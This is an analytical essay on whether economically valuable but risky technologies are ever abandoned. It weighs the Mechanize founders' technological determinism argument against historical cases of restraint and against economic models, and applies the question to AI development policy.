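# Whether profitable but socially risky technologies get abandoned, and what this means for AI

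## What the claim says and what would count against it

Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and competition, rather than choice, determine which technologies people develop. Its proponents often also claim that people rarely leave an economically beneficial technology unused. On this view, if a technology promises a large enough gain, somebody will develop it despite the risks to others, and objectors can at most influence who does so first. For artificial intelligence (AI), this implies that warnings about danger will change little, because too many firms and states stand to profit. Critics point to technologies that people could have had but went without, including weather weapons and, in several countries, nuclear power.

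Part of this dispute is about history. Another part arises because the two sides have different claims in mind.

### Versions of the claim

Andy Grove, who led the chipmaker Intel, gave a sweeping version of the claim in 1998: "Whatever can be done, will be done." He added that if established firms hold back, newcomers will act, and if regulation blocks one industry, a new, unregulated one will emerge. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf places this line alongside confident forecasts of human cloning from the same years. He argues that calling a technology inevitable moves the debate from "if" to "when" before anyone has shown that the technology is worth having.

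The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is more careful. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, explains it as the claim that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Sandberg does not read this literally, since time and matter are finite and there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, and the wish of one person or small group may be enough to bring a capability about. It also allows very long delays, so Charles Babbage's programmable mechanical calculator counts as a success, even though he planned it in the 1820s and builders completed most of it only in 1991.

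Someone deciding whether to invest in a technology, or to ban it, needs to know whether it will be used soon. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists the time frame of predictions as one of three questions that divide those who expect AI to transform society from those who doubt it. It also distinguishes a strong position, that the transformation is inevitable, from a weak one, that it is likely. The science fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge took the strong position in 1983. Bostrom took the weak one, because his prediction depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and nobody can guarantee either in advance. The claim that profitable technologies are rarely abandoned is also a weak one. A single refusal would refute it if it were that they are never abandoned, but as it stands it could be true despite a good many refusals.

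Another version of the claim is that everyone who could profit from a technology will adopt it. The narrowest version covers only some technologies. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, holds that attempts to prevent a technology fail when the technology offers its adopters "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

An invented case shows how these versions differ. Suppose that in 1950 a chemist finds a way of firing cement that cuts the cost of a tonne from $100 to $80 but releases dust that makes people downwind ill. Twenty countries make cement. Firms in six of them adopt the process within five years. Nine countries ban it until 1985, and five never allow it, although their own cement makers keep asking. This history fits the version on which someone eventually uses the technology. It refutes the version on which everyone who could profit from the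 technology uses it, since firms in five countries went without a saving of $20 a tonne. Whether use came "soon" depends on which countries count, since firms in six adopted the process within five years but nine countries didn't allow it for thirty-five. The history doesn't count against the narrow version if a saving of one fifth is too small to be an overwhelming advantage.

Drago objects to this defence in *Technocalvinism*. Whenever a society does without some technology, a defender of the narrow version can conclude that the technology's advantage was not decisive, so no evidence could count against the narrow version. The objection is fair if the defender picks the threshold afterwards, but not if they commit beforehand to a figure, such as a halving of costs, and then look for technologies above it that people refused. Bostrom's version has a similar weakness that a threshold can't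 fix. It has no deadline, so a technology that has gone unused for eighty years may still come into use later. Historical cases are therefore most useful for testing the versions that give a date or list the expected users.

### Stages, values and kinds of restraint

A technology's progress can stop at several points. Invention is the first demonstration that something works. Development turns it into a usable product or system. Deployment is when its maker puts it into service, and adoption is when users take it up. A very long time can pass between one step and the next. Drago points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew the wheel and put it on children's toys, yet moved their goods without it. University lecture notes by Mack list three ways to stop a technology: ending the research, doing the research but never building the technology, or building it but never using it.

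The choice of stage matters in practice. Sandberg finds that bans affect research and commercial sale more than the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work openly in organisations that try to obey the law, and they want funding and prestige from the rest of society. Businesses try to avoid lawsuits. But a drug smuggler is already breaking the law, so another ban is little deterrent.

Restraint means not developing or not using a technology that one could develop or use, for whatever reason. Restraint that ends, so that the technology is used later than it could have been, is a delay. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives an example: the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Abandonment means stopping work on a technology,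 or its use, with no plan to resume. Restraint also includes deciding not to build a proposed system. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, call this "non-development" for AI systems and reserve "abandonment" for decisions to stop building or using one.

The remaining terms concern money, and the cement process can supply the figures. A plant that makes a million tonnes a year saves $20 million by switching. It passes $5 million of this on to customers through lower prices and keeps $15 million. That $15 million is the private value of the process: what the party deciding on a technology expects to gain from it, after the costs which that party itself bears. The dust, meanwhile, costs the neighbours $30 million a year in illness. Social value is the gains to everyone minus the costs to everyone, including people who had no say:

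social value = 15 + 5 − 30 = −$10 million a year.

The neighbours' illness and the customers' $5 million are both externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. An owner who considers only private value will install the process, although society as a whole loses by it.

Now suppose a nearly free filter traps the dust. Social value rises to $20 million, of which the owner keeps $15 million. The owner's value capture, the share of a technology's social value that its developer can turn into income, is 75%. For many technologies the share is far lower. A discovery may be very valuable to the public but worth almost nothing to any firm that could produce it, so it can go unused without any firm having turned down a large profit.

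Adoption pressure is the loss a firm or state expects if it declines a technology that its rivals use. If the other plants install the process and cut their prices by $12 a tonne, an owner who refuses it but has to match their prices loses $12 million a year. The loss is the same even if the owner dislikes the dust and would have been content with the old kilns. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarizes a 2015 argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that economic and military competition constrains the overall outcome even when each party can make uncompetitive choices for a time. If so, one firm's brief refusal is weak evidence about what the whole industry will eventually do.

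Belief in the claim can help make it true. Fisher and Severini observe that believing in AI's transformative future creates pressure to get there first. A company that is sure its rivals will build something may start before any of them has built it, because it expects to lose out otherwise.

### A test for counterexamples

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has collected cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It defines a resisted temptation as a situation in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from pursuing a technology, but held back because of concerns, its own or other people's, about harms that would not fall directly on it. The group studies when forces such as ethical objections, risks to people with no recourse, or risks the decision-maker does not believe in can outweigh large, concrete incentives. It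 has investigated nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials.

This definition is narrower than "a profitable technology that went unused". Grace recalls that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans. The delay counts against the idea that valuable technologies arrive promptly, but it doesn't fit the definition because nobody held penicillin back for the sake of other people. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has a separate list for cases where people failed to pursue something valuable for other reasons. One candidate is the slow start of nuclear weapons research in the Second World War.

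Five questions follow from the definition and from the versions of the claim:

1. Was the technology feasible at the time?
2. Could the actor who held back have captured enough of its value to profit?
3. Did concern for others stop it, or did cost, a better substitute or something else?
4. Did the restraint last?
5. Did it hold everywhere?

Weather warfare shows why the first question is whether a technology was feasible. A 1977 convention prohibits the hostile use of environmental modification, but its signatories may have given up very little. Sandberg notes that the cloud seeding the United States tried in Vietnam was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather control still does not exist.

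On the second question, we need to identify who would benefit from a technology, not just add up its benefits to the world. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reports that the three cases AI Impacts investigated involved value in the hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but that nobody knows whether the temptation to any particular decision-maker was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. AI Impacts' geoengineering study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), names specific actors and rules out coastal cities because levees would protect them at a similar or lower price.

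The motive for a ban is harder to establish. Canada prohibited margarine, a cheap and useful product, from 1886 to 1949, and Sandberg attributes this largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. Incumbents often justify such campaigns by appealing to the public interest, so the official reasons for a ban are poor evidence of what drove it. The margarine case still counts against the plain claim that profitable products get used, but it provides little evidence about whether concern for other people can stop them.

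For the third question, the test must use the private value that the actor could have expected before anyone imposed a penalty for harm to others, net of the costs of materials, labour and failure. Otherwise the claim becomes true by definition. Suppose that a government fines the cement plant $25 million a year for its dust, and the process now loses the owner money. A determinist can then say that it was never a profitable technology and so never a counterexample. By that reasoning, no effective law could ever count as evidence against the claim.

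The last two questions determine which version of the claim a case can count against. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private funders continued to support it and several states funded it themselves. Sandberg's survey of bans, from encryption software to chemical weapons, found that none was completely effective. A partly effective ban is still a counterexample to universal adoption, and often causes a long delay, but it doesn't refute the "someone, eventually" version.

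### Why "rarely" is hard to measure

To say how often people refuse profitable technologies, one would need a fraction. With R for the profitable technologies that people refused and U for those they used,

rate of refusal = R / (R + U).

Nobody knows how many profitable technologies have been refused or how many there have been in total. A count of 160 refusals would mean a rate of 40% if there were 400 profitable technologies, and 1% if there were 16,000. Grace writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", which is true if we count everything that could physically exist, including her example of a machine for spreading caviar on roads. She concedes that worthless machines are not evidence against the claim and also lists valuable ones, but that list relies on guesses about economic value rather than measurements. It is also unclear what counts as one technology. Nuclear power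 could be one technology that the world adopted, or several dozen national decisions, some of which were to reject it.

The records also underrepresent projects abandoned early. Chappidi and Singh searched a public repository of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, and found 91 systems that their owners had given up. Of these, 77 (85%) ended after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage. These figures don't show that AI projects are seldom abandoned early, because the repository relies on public reports, mostly about systems already in use, and few people publish anything about a system that was never built. Chappidi and Singh therefore ran a separate survey of practitioners.

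*Paths Untaken*, Matthijs Maas's 2022 essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes a second distortion. People remember new weapons and failed arms control treaties, while proposals that nobody built end up in footnotes. When a state turns down a promising technology over its risks, later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been workable. They then count the decision as a sound engineering judgement instead of a refusal.

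Maas concludes that people underestimate how common restraint has been. That is plausible, but people sometimes overstate restraint too. Writers on technology bans often cite an Ottoman prohibition of printing that supposedly lasted three centuries, but Sandberg finds little evidence for a comprehensive ban and suspects the claim is a European story about Ottoman backwardness. AI Impacts gathered its candidate cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then picked promising ones. This method can show that refusals exist, but not how common they are.

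### Maas's survey

The figure of 160 above comes from an online comment by Maas on the research behind the essay. Maas wrote that the collection had about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment after development, and that many needed much further analysis. The essay sorts the delays, some of which lasted for centuries, by six apparent causes.

| Cause of delay | Example in Maas's essay |
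|---|---|
| Nobody saw an easy improvement | The flying shuttle came to weaving in 1733, after five thousand years |
| Doubt about the law | Investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries, wrongly believing that Parliament had outlawed them |
| Local culture | Electric cars matched petrol cars in the US market in the 1900s, then declined as buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring |
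| Government policy | Japan's Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms for 250 years |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | Rivalries held up India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles |
| Earlier technical choices | Hardware and funding favoured symbolic AI, which may have set neural networks back by decades |

These cases count against any strong version of "soon", but hardly any of them shows people resisting a temptation. The sawmill investors misunderstood the law, and the weavers missed an opportunity. Only the firearms ban looks like a decision to give up something useful, and the ruler may have disarmed his subjects for his own safety.

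A second group in the essay comes closer, because it consists of technologies that governments envisioned and then deliberately dropped. The United States decided against nuclear-powered cruise missiles and other exotic delivery systems out of concern about risks and treaty commitments. The physicist Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, with 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most produced no weapons. Nearly everything in this group was a state project, and much of it was military, so the value at stake was strategic advantage more than income. The group is therefore evidence about what states will do under rivalry, and only indirectly about whether firms will give up profit.

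Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish. In some cases officials thought, rightly or wrongly, that a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others the cause was political instability, institutional quarrels or diplomatic haggling. He sees genuine concern over risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". By his account, most of the candidates would therefore fail the third question of the test. Still, he judges the record of restraint to be better than rational self-interest would predict and better than people at the time often expected. The comparison with expectations is safer, because it requires only examples of technologies that people at the time thought inevitable and that never came, while the comparison with self-interest would require an estimate of what each party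 stood to gain.

Maas also does not think the record carries over easily to AI. Several things helped past unilateral restraint: long development programmes with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, a single institution's firm ownership of the technology, and public aversion. These are absent or weaker in AI, which also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban are similar: large and visible infrastructure, few people who want the technology, and one point of decision. The biggest AI data centres meet the first condition for now, but AI fits the other two poorly because many firms in several countries are competing to sell it.

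Even the first condition may not hold for long. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they come to agree that they must. Most AI chips are in US data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly, and companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on how to train models efficiently across scattered hardware. AI companies are also racing to automate their own research, which could make restrictions on research infeasible. Nobody knows how far hardware can spread before governments lose the ability to restrain AI, and they may find out only after they have lost it.

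## The argument that profitable technologies always get used

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (October 2025), the founders of Mechanize, defend technological determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization, at least roughly. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

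The authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since their company sells the automation they call inevitable. They end the essay with a job advertisement for software engineers. Drago, their most detailed critic, also has an interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building a rival kind of AI meant to work for individual people.

### The steps of the argument

The essay's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

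1. Inventions arrive soon after they become possible.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other converge on the same tools.
3. Whoever declines a large advantage falls behind.
4. Bans can therefore delay a technology that offers such an advantage, but they cannot prevent it.

Barnett and colleagues then apply this argument to AI. They reason that because a machine could in principle perform any task, AI could raise productivity almost everywhere, and a nation that refuses it will soon be far behind. They also expect that in virtually every job, competition will eventually favor AI that replaces workers over AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum, for example, can still clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

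The view that competition defeats bans is much older. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann warned that the effects of new technology were becoming too large for a finite planet and its political units. An annotated reprint, Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), includes his reasons for rejecting prohibition. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to keep apart for long, and that even military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. Harmful techniques also have military uses, so whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage. A ban would therefore have to be worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts.

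Von Neumann's forecasts were less accurate than his reasoning might suggest. He thought people would probably intervene in the climate within a few decades, and wrote that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". The blog's editor points out that more than sixty years later, scientists still could not predict the effects of such interventions well enough, and that nuclear weapons had spread less than people expected in the 1950s.

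Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is a weaker claim than the Mechanize argument because it doesn't specify when technologies will be developed or in what order. Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, a claim that needs more evidence.

### Simultaneous invention

People who make this argument say that technologies arrive quickly because separate inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process now used to smelt the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones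 at the same patent office. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

These cases show that one inventor's refusal will rarely stop a cheap and obvious invention, because another inventor can take their place. If Bell had given up the telephone because he feared its effects on society, Gray could have supplied one almost at once.

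The cases reveal less about how soon inventions come. Suppose that several inventors work independently on a device and that, between them, they succeed at an average rate of λ times a year. The average wait for the first success is 1/λ years. The chance that somebody else also succeeds within the following year, before hearing the news, is

1 − e^(−λ).

If this happened with half of all inventions, λ would be about 0.7 and the average wait about seventeen months. But this wouldn't show that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, because the wait is measured from when the inventors start work. Duplicates would be just as common if everyone ignored a feasible device for a century and ten teams then took it up.

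Penicillin was similarly neglected for eleven years after Fleming's observation in 1928. Grace also points to the thousands of years before that, when various people noticed that moulds, other fungi or plants held back bacteria. They made so little use of this that it still counted as a discovery in the 1920s. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. This directly challenges the premise, because the potential benefit was enormous and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back.

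Language models offer evidence on both sides. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), replies that the computing power for the much weaker GPT-2 existed more than a decade before anyone trained it, and that the delay occurred because people didn't know whether it was worth doing. These claims can both be true, since the delay probably shrank because early models convinced investors that larger ones would be profitable.

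A technology's cost also affects how long a refusal can delay it. One person with modest backing could develop a telephone or a smelting process, but the atomic bomb required a huge state project. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks it is unclear when, or possibly even whether, anyone would have built the bomb if the United States had not done so during the Second World War. This is one historian's judgement about a counterfactual, but when very few parties can afford a project, λ is small and a single refusal can cause a long delay. The American project also illustrates Fisher and Severini's point that belief in a coming technology creates pressure to be first, since its leaders wrongly believed that Germany was ahead.

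Even where simultaneous invention is common, it shows only that people were able to come up with an idea, not that they will use it. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect there, partly because printing Chinese required thousands of characters rather than the few dozen letters European printers needed.

### Convergence between separate societies

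When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met the Aztecs, whose civilization had developed apart from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues list features the two societies shared, including irrigated farming, street grids around a central plaza, currency, dyed cotton clothing, tax officials and professional armies. They compare this with how vertebrates and cephalopods separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. They think such cases suggest that problems often have only one efficient solution.

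The list contains only similarities, but Drago adds cases where societies differed. The Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, and the Incas loaded packs onto llamas but never harnessed them to a vehicle. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states with complex bureaucracies. Greek craftsmen built a geared computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These examples refute the idea that every society finds the same tools in the same order, but not the looser claim that most societies eventually find many of the same ones.

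Convergence also provides little evidence about whether societies would restrain a risky technology. Irrigation, cotton and street grids mostly served the people who adopted them, and the essay mentions no one in either society who wanted to forbid them to protect others. When two societies separately adopt a useful technology that nobody opposes, that doesn't show what either would do with one that endangers its neighbours.

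However, the differences between the two civilizations do support another part of the argument, the claim that a society can do without a technology for a very long time and then suffer for it when it meets a rival. Spain had ocean-going ships and a greater capacity for organised violence, and the Aztec state was gone within a few years of contact.

### When competition selects technologies

The best theoretical support for this part of the argument comes from Dafoe (2015), who proposes that military and economic competition pushes societies onto particular paths. Societies that adopt whatever makes them richer or stronger tend to conquer the others, outcompete them or provoke them into imitation. After centuries of this, the surviving societies may look as if they had to turn out as they did, even though people made real choices at every step. On this account determinists and their critics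 can both be right, because determinists are looking at selection over centuries and their critics at choices on a smaller scale, such as those made in a single laboratory.

The mechanism needs rivals, a technology that makes a large difference to the contest between them, and enough time, all of which vary. PoliSciData, summarizing research on technology adoption across countries, reports that states adopt new technologies faster when power is more widely spread among them and competition between them is stronger. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, which is consistent with competition causing the difference. If so, the "unavoidable economic incentives" of the Mechanize essay strengthen and weaken with international politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of forecasts about AI and extinction, also objects that determinism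 understates how institutions and interests shape technologies, though it accepts that determinism draws attention to hard limits on what is possible, such as the energy that machines need.

The size of the advantage matters most. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2% to 3% a year. After ten years it is 10% richer, and it needs about seventy years to become twice as rich. If the technology raises growth to 10% a year instead, the adopter is twice as rich in a little over nine years. A country could tolerate the smaller gap for decades for the sake of safety, but few governments would tolerate the larger one. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to create the larger gap, and their argument depends much more on that forecast than on the history of the telephone.

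Grace's objection also applies here. The penalty for building dangerous AI can outweigh the incentive to build it. She suspects that people who think about AI overlook this because they tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, which makes a finite penalty seem negligible beside the incentive. She adds that there is no economic incentive to build an AI system that would cost its makers more than it earned them. They might build one by mistake, but better information can prevent such mistakes.

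### Bans that failed

Barnett and colleagues support their conclusion with four technologies that governments tried to restrict.

In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchies controlled printing through licences and censorship. The paper counts this as a failure because Protestantism kept growing. But licences allowed printing, and these rulers wanted to control what printers published rather than get rid of presses.

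In the early nineteenth century, Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery. The law was meant to keep an advantage at home, and Britain went on using the machines throughout. Smugglers took the designs abroad, and industries grew up elsewhere in Europe and in the United States.

In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a back door into encrypted communications. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Here too, the government planned to keep encrypting its own messages.

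In all three cases, a government tried to deny others a technology that it was willing to use or permit on its own terms. The cases are good evidence that denial is difficult when a smuggler can carry the design in a bag or anyone can copy the software, but weak evidence about restraint, because no government gave up anything valuable for the sake of others. A state that keeps using a technology while forbidding it to its rivals also gives them a strong reason to acquire it.

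Nuclear weapons are a better test because no conventional weapon comes close to their power. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread, but far more considered them and went without. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, while nine states have nuclear weapons today. Lovely notes that in the 1960s and 1970s many analysts feared that every country able to build the bomb would do so. He attributes the smaller number to deliberate statecraft, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The world's stock of warheads has also fallen to less than a fifth of its 1986 peak.

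A determinist can answer that many of these states gave up little, because an ally with nuclear weapons protected them. This is plausible for West Germany or Japan, but less so for Sweden and Switzerland, which explored building the bomb and belonged to no alliance. Neither country fell far behind its neighbours afterwards. So the nuclear record counts against the premise that anyone who declines a large advantage must fall behind. It does not refute the narrower conclusion, since the weapons exist and no treaty has removed them. It is also weak evidence about motives, which Maas found hard to establish.

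### The replies to counterexamples

Barnett and colleagues respond to two cases that seem to contradict their argument. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do about the same job at nearly the same cost. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades or even centuries to give a country a competitive advantage.

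Both replies make economic sense, because a substitute or a slow payoff reduces what a country loses by refusing a technology. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit of $1 billion that arrives in fifty years is worth only about $87 million today, so declining it takes little restraint.

Together, though, the replies narrow the claim to technologies that have no close substitute and offer a quick payoff and an overwhelming advantage. Drago's charge that the claim is unfalsifiable fails if a defender sets thresholds for these conditions beforehand. A technology would then refute the claim if it met all three conditions and several parties had been able to build it for about twenty years, but none had used it. The claim would still be hard to refute, because a single user anywhere would disqualify the technology as a counterexample.

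Barnett and colleagues also apply their conditions unevenly. They exclude nuclear power and cloning as not tempting enough, but include encryption software, which gave nobody in the 1990s an overwhelming economic or military advantage. If encryption counts as a case where restraint failed, technologies of similar value where restraint succeeded should count too.

Narrowing the claim also leaves few cases to learn from. Suppose that people successfully refuse one in four of the technologies that meet the conditions. There would still be about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that restraint failed in all of four cases chosen at random. Even if people refused half of such technologies, the chance would be one in sixteen. The four cases offered for the claim were not chosen at random, so they can't establish that restraint always fails, even if we accept all of them.

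Another weakness of the reply about substitutes is that policy partly determines which substitutes are available. Drago observes that governments and investors paid to develop renewable energy for a long time before it could compete with fossil fuels. He hopes for something similar with AI that assists workers, which could get cheaper and better as more people buy it. This is a serious objection to the claim that nobody can steer technology, but it's less convincing as a forecast about AI. When Drago wrote, he could point out that autonomous agents were clumsy. By August 2026, Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) described AI systems as having gone in five years from barely forming a sentence to committing cybercrime autonomously. AI that assists workers now has to compete with much stronger AI that replaces them.

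### How many people would have to refuse

Mechanize writes that the only choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. This assumes that many others could do so, which Borretti doubts. He counts only two companies at the frontier of AI, both in the same city, and only two countries in the race, the United States and China. Moving the frontier slightly forward costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and the few people who know how to do it keep moving between the same firms. North Korea built a nuclear weapon despite being poor, while he considers all of Europe irrelevant to frontier AI. He questions how something so centralized can be inevitable.

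Borretti's count of companies is strict, since it leaves out Google, and *The Closing Window* gives reasons to think that the concentration may not last. But the objection does weaken the premise that if one developer stops, another will build the technology. Bell could not have stopped the telephone, because Gray was ready with his own. If only a handful of organisations can build a technology, they may be able to stop it by agreement, and a government can find them. Lovely points out that training an advanced model requires large numbers of specialised chips from a highly concentrated industry, so regulators could set a threshold that affects only developers able to spend more than $100 million on one training run. In this respect AI development looks more like nuclear weapons than encryption software, although a finished model is software that anyone with a copy can spread.

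Having only a few companies in an industry doesn't by itself produce restraint. A company with a few rivals may feel more pressure than one with a hundred, because it can see who would overtake it if it slowed down. Lovely himself reports that leading AI companies skip precautions their own safety teams want, because testing slows releases and takes resources. He expects more restraint from governments, which care about employment and social stability as well as growth.

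Another objection to the Mechanize argument is that one person's decision can matter enormously. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A different decision might have led to nuclear war. This is weaker evidence about which technologies people develop, because Petrov's decision affected the use of weapons that the two countries had already built. A case in which one person's decision prevented a whole class of weapons from being built would count against the argument more directly.

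### From "eventually" to "now"

Several complaints about determinism concern its consequences rather than its premises. Drago named his essay after John Calvin's doctrine of predestination because he thinks belief in inevitability lets people feel blameless for what they build. He also quotes Barnett's earlier estimate of a two-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within a hundred years. Lovely objects that, in the few polls on the question, large majorities of Americans said they did not want superhuman AI. These may be good reasons to want restraint, but an unwelcome outcome can still be unavoidable. Public opposition comes closest to affecting the argument itself, because voters can change what a government stands to gain or lose.

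If true, Borretti's claim that humans would not share in the wealth of a superintelligent economy is relevant to the argument's premises. A state that expected to lose control of its AI would have nothing to gain by building it first, and China would have the same reason to hold back as the United States. But governments and companies act on what they believe, and many expect to profit.

Both Drago and Lovely ask why anyone who thinks a technology is inevitable would bother to recruit or persuade people. Mechanize can consistently answer that it wants full automation to come sooner, but this implies that the date is not fixed. If one company's work can bring full automation forward by five years, then laws, boycotts or a shortage of willing engineers can presumably delay it by as much.

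Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, because almost anything may happen over the whole future of humanity. The fact that something will happen eventually doesn't mean we should do it today, just as the fact that we will die someday gives us no reason to die now. Lovely similarly insists that it matters whether AI reaches human level in five, twenty or a hundred years. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, so their case against delay rests on the benefits they expect from full automation, such as medical cures and great material abundance, and not on its inevitability.

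## Why firms adopt a risky technology earlier than society would

If people can bring a technology forward or hold it back, when it arrives depends on who decides and what they stand to gain. Firms have two reasons to choose a date other than the one best for everyone. They don't pay for all the harm they do to others, which leads them to adopt too much, too soon. They also can't keep all the benefit they create, which leads them to develop too little.

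### Benefits that the developer cannot keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to customers, because rivals copy new products and prices fall.

Let B be the benefits of a technology, C the cost of developing it and H the harm it does to others. The developer keeps a share v of the benefits and pays for a share f of the harm. Then

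the developer goes ahead if vB > C + fH,

society gains if B > C + H.

Suppose a soil test would save farmers $1 billion, do no harm and cost $50 million to develop. If the developer captured 2.2% of the benefit, which is Nordhaus's average, its revenue would be $22 million and it would lose $28 million, so nobody would develop the test, although society would gain $950 million. Now suppose a gambling app gives its users $100 million of enjoyment, costs $20 million to build and does $200 million of harm to their families. If the company keeps half the benefit and pays for a tenth of the harm, it makes $10 million while society loses $120 million.

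Nordhaus's estimate strengthens Korzekwa's doubt about how much any one decision-maker stood to gain in AI Impacts' cases. At his estimate of 2.2%, the developer of a technology worth $500 billion to the world would get $11 billion. But that figure is an average over a whole economy, and some developers keep far more. It also describes people who create technologies, not those who use them. The owner of the cement plant kept most of the saving from a process that somebody else may have invented. If developers capture little of a technology's value, they may not develop it, but this does much less to stop firms from adopting a technology that already exists.

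### A model of adoption under risk

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) worked out when a firm and a society would each switch to a technology that might prove disastrous. The economy in their model has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology causes damage each year. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality because, for instance, a system that writes better text can also write better disinformation.

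Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so t years without a disaster multiply the odds that one is coming by e^(−λt). With λ = 0.05, an initial probability of 20% falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster.

In the model, when a disaster reveals that a new technology is harmful, each sector using it has some chance of being unable to stop. Without this irreversibility, everyone could adopt the technology at once and abandon it if it proved harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might find it impossible to remove language models even after learning that they harm students.

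Society should adopt the new technology in a sector if

αQN − QO > μλη [QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| QO, QN | Quality of the old and the new technology | 1 and 2 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| μ | Current probability that a disaster is coming | 0.2 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 0.05 |
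| η | Chance that the sector cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which society discounts the future | 0.04 |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth of the two qualities | 0.02 and 0.026 |
| δ | Yearly damage to society per unit of QN | 3 |
| γ | The part of δ that the firm itself bears | 1.73 |

The left side is the extra output this year. The bracket on the right is the loss from being trapped with the new technology. Dividing a yearly amount by the discount rate minus the amount's growth rate gives the present value of receiving it forever. So QO/(ρ − gO) is the present value of what the sector would have produced after going back to the old technology, and (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN) is the present value of what it produces, net of damage, if it can't go back. The factor μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and traps the sector.

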